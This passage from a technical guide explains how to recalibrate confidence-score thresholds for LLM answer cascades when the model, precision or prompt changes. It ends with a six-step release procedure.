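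A larger step size γ makes the setting respond faster to a change but also makes it fluctuate more. *Conformal Inference for Online Prediction with Arbitrary Distribution Shifts* (2022), a follow-up paper, notes that the theory favours larger steps when shifts are larger. Model updates are rare and sudden, so a step size that suits normal weeks will be too slow on the day of a switch.

A confidence gate could use a similar rule. With a 10% target, it might raise its threshold by 0.009 after each wrong accepted answer and lower it by 0.001 after each right one. But this requires knowing whether accepted answers were right, and in most cascades nobody checks them. If people check 20 a day, collecting 18,100 outcomes would take two and a half years. The proof also doesn't carry over directly to the error rate among accepted answers, since a gate that accepts nothing gets no feedback. Online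 adjustment therefore suits applications such as forecasting, where the correct answer is known soon after each prediction, and can supplement a refit in others.

Some systems adjust their thresholds from user feedback. Talukder and Haque, whose assistant offers hints during conversations, recommend a well-calibrated model for this because the adjustment uses the probabilities' values as well as their order. Of their six gates, the one that ranked pauses best was also the worst calibrated.

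### When no threshold will work

Recalibration can't repair a damaged ranking. Zhang and Yang fitted order-preserving maps between the scores of old and new judges. The maps corrected the average shift but removed less than 8% of the variation in score changes across proposals. Giving the old and new judges the same facts about each proposal didn't restore the old scores either.

If the confidence score ranks answers too poorly after the change, the deployer needs a different score, and it should use a different kind of evidence. Switching from one token-based score to another is unlikely to help much. Salem and colleagues compared several scores on Qwen3-4B at the same error target. The probability of the chosen option, its lead over the runner-up and the entropy each let the model answer 84% to 85% of questions. A trained combination of scores let it answer 77.2%, and a classifier trained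 to predict correctness only 5.0%.

Agreement between repeated answers is a more distinct signal, and it works without logprobs. In *Conformal Cascade*, each option's score is 1 minus the share of samples that chose it. If 16 samples give A ten times, B four times, and C and D once each, the scores are 0.375 for A, 0.75 for B and about 0.94 for C and D. With a cut-off of 0.50, only A passes, so the cascade accepts it. At 0.80, B passes too, and the cascade escalates because two candidates remain. It also escalates if no option passes. The cut-off still has to be recalibrated on labelled examples for each model, and the extra samples add to the cost.

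If the scores are bunched, the deployer can use the same remedy or change the prompt's scoring instructions. In Dai and Wang's tests, for example, a 0 to 20 scale gave more distinct values than a 0 to 100 scale. If nothing works, the deployer can keep the old model until its shutdown date and meanwhile look for another replacement.

### A release procedure

The following procedure combines these methods for a planned change of model, precision or prompt.

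1. Store the threshold in the same file as the exact model version, numerical precision, serving software, prompt version and scoring method. When the program starts, it should compare this record with the running system and stop if anything differs, which turns a silent failure into a visible one. The file should also include a few test questions with their expected scores, because stored settings aren't always the ones in use. Laya's configuration file, for example, listed a temperature of 0.1006 for long option lists, but the software replaced any value below 0.5 with 0.5.

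2. Run the old and new versions side by side on the same labelled questions and on a sample of recent traffic. Each version should write its own answers, using the prompt and code that will go live. Check for missing scores, then for bunching and changes in order, as in the audit described earlier.

3. Refit the threshold on some of the labelled questions and test it on the rest. If there are too few labels to support an error limit, match the old escalation rate on the traffic sample and compare the two versions' accuracy on whatever labels exist. Treat the result as temporary and start labelling accepted answers.

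4. Send a small share of live traffic to the new version and compare its escalation rate with the rate from the side-by-side test. Label accepted answers from just above the threshold first, but include some with higher scores.

5. Switch the model and its threshold in a single step, and keep the old pair together. Otherwise, an engineer who rolls back the model in an emergency may leave the new threshold in place.

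6. Escalate whenever a score is missing or is not a number, and test for this before comparing the score with the threshold. Khan and Misri's code applies the same principle to thresholds: if a group of questions has no stored threshold, the gate treats it as infinite and accepts nothing. This rule can be expensive during an outage, as in the logprobs case described earlier, so the program should count missing scores separately and raise an alarm when their share increases.
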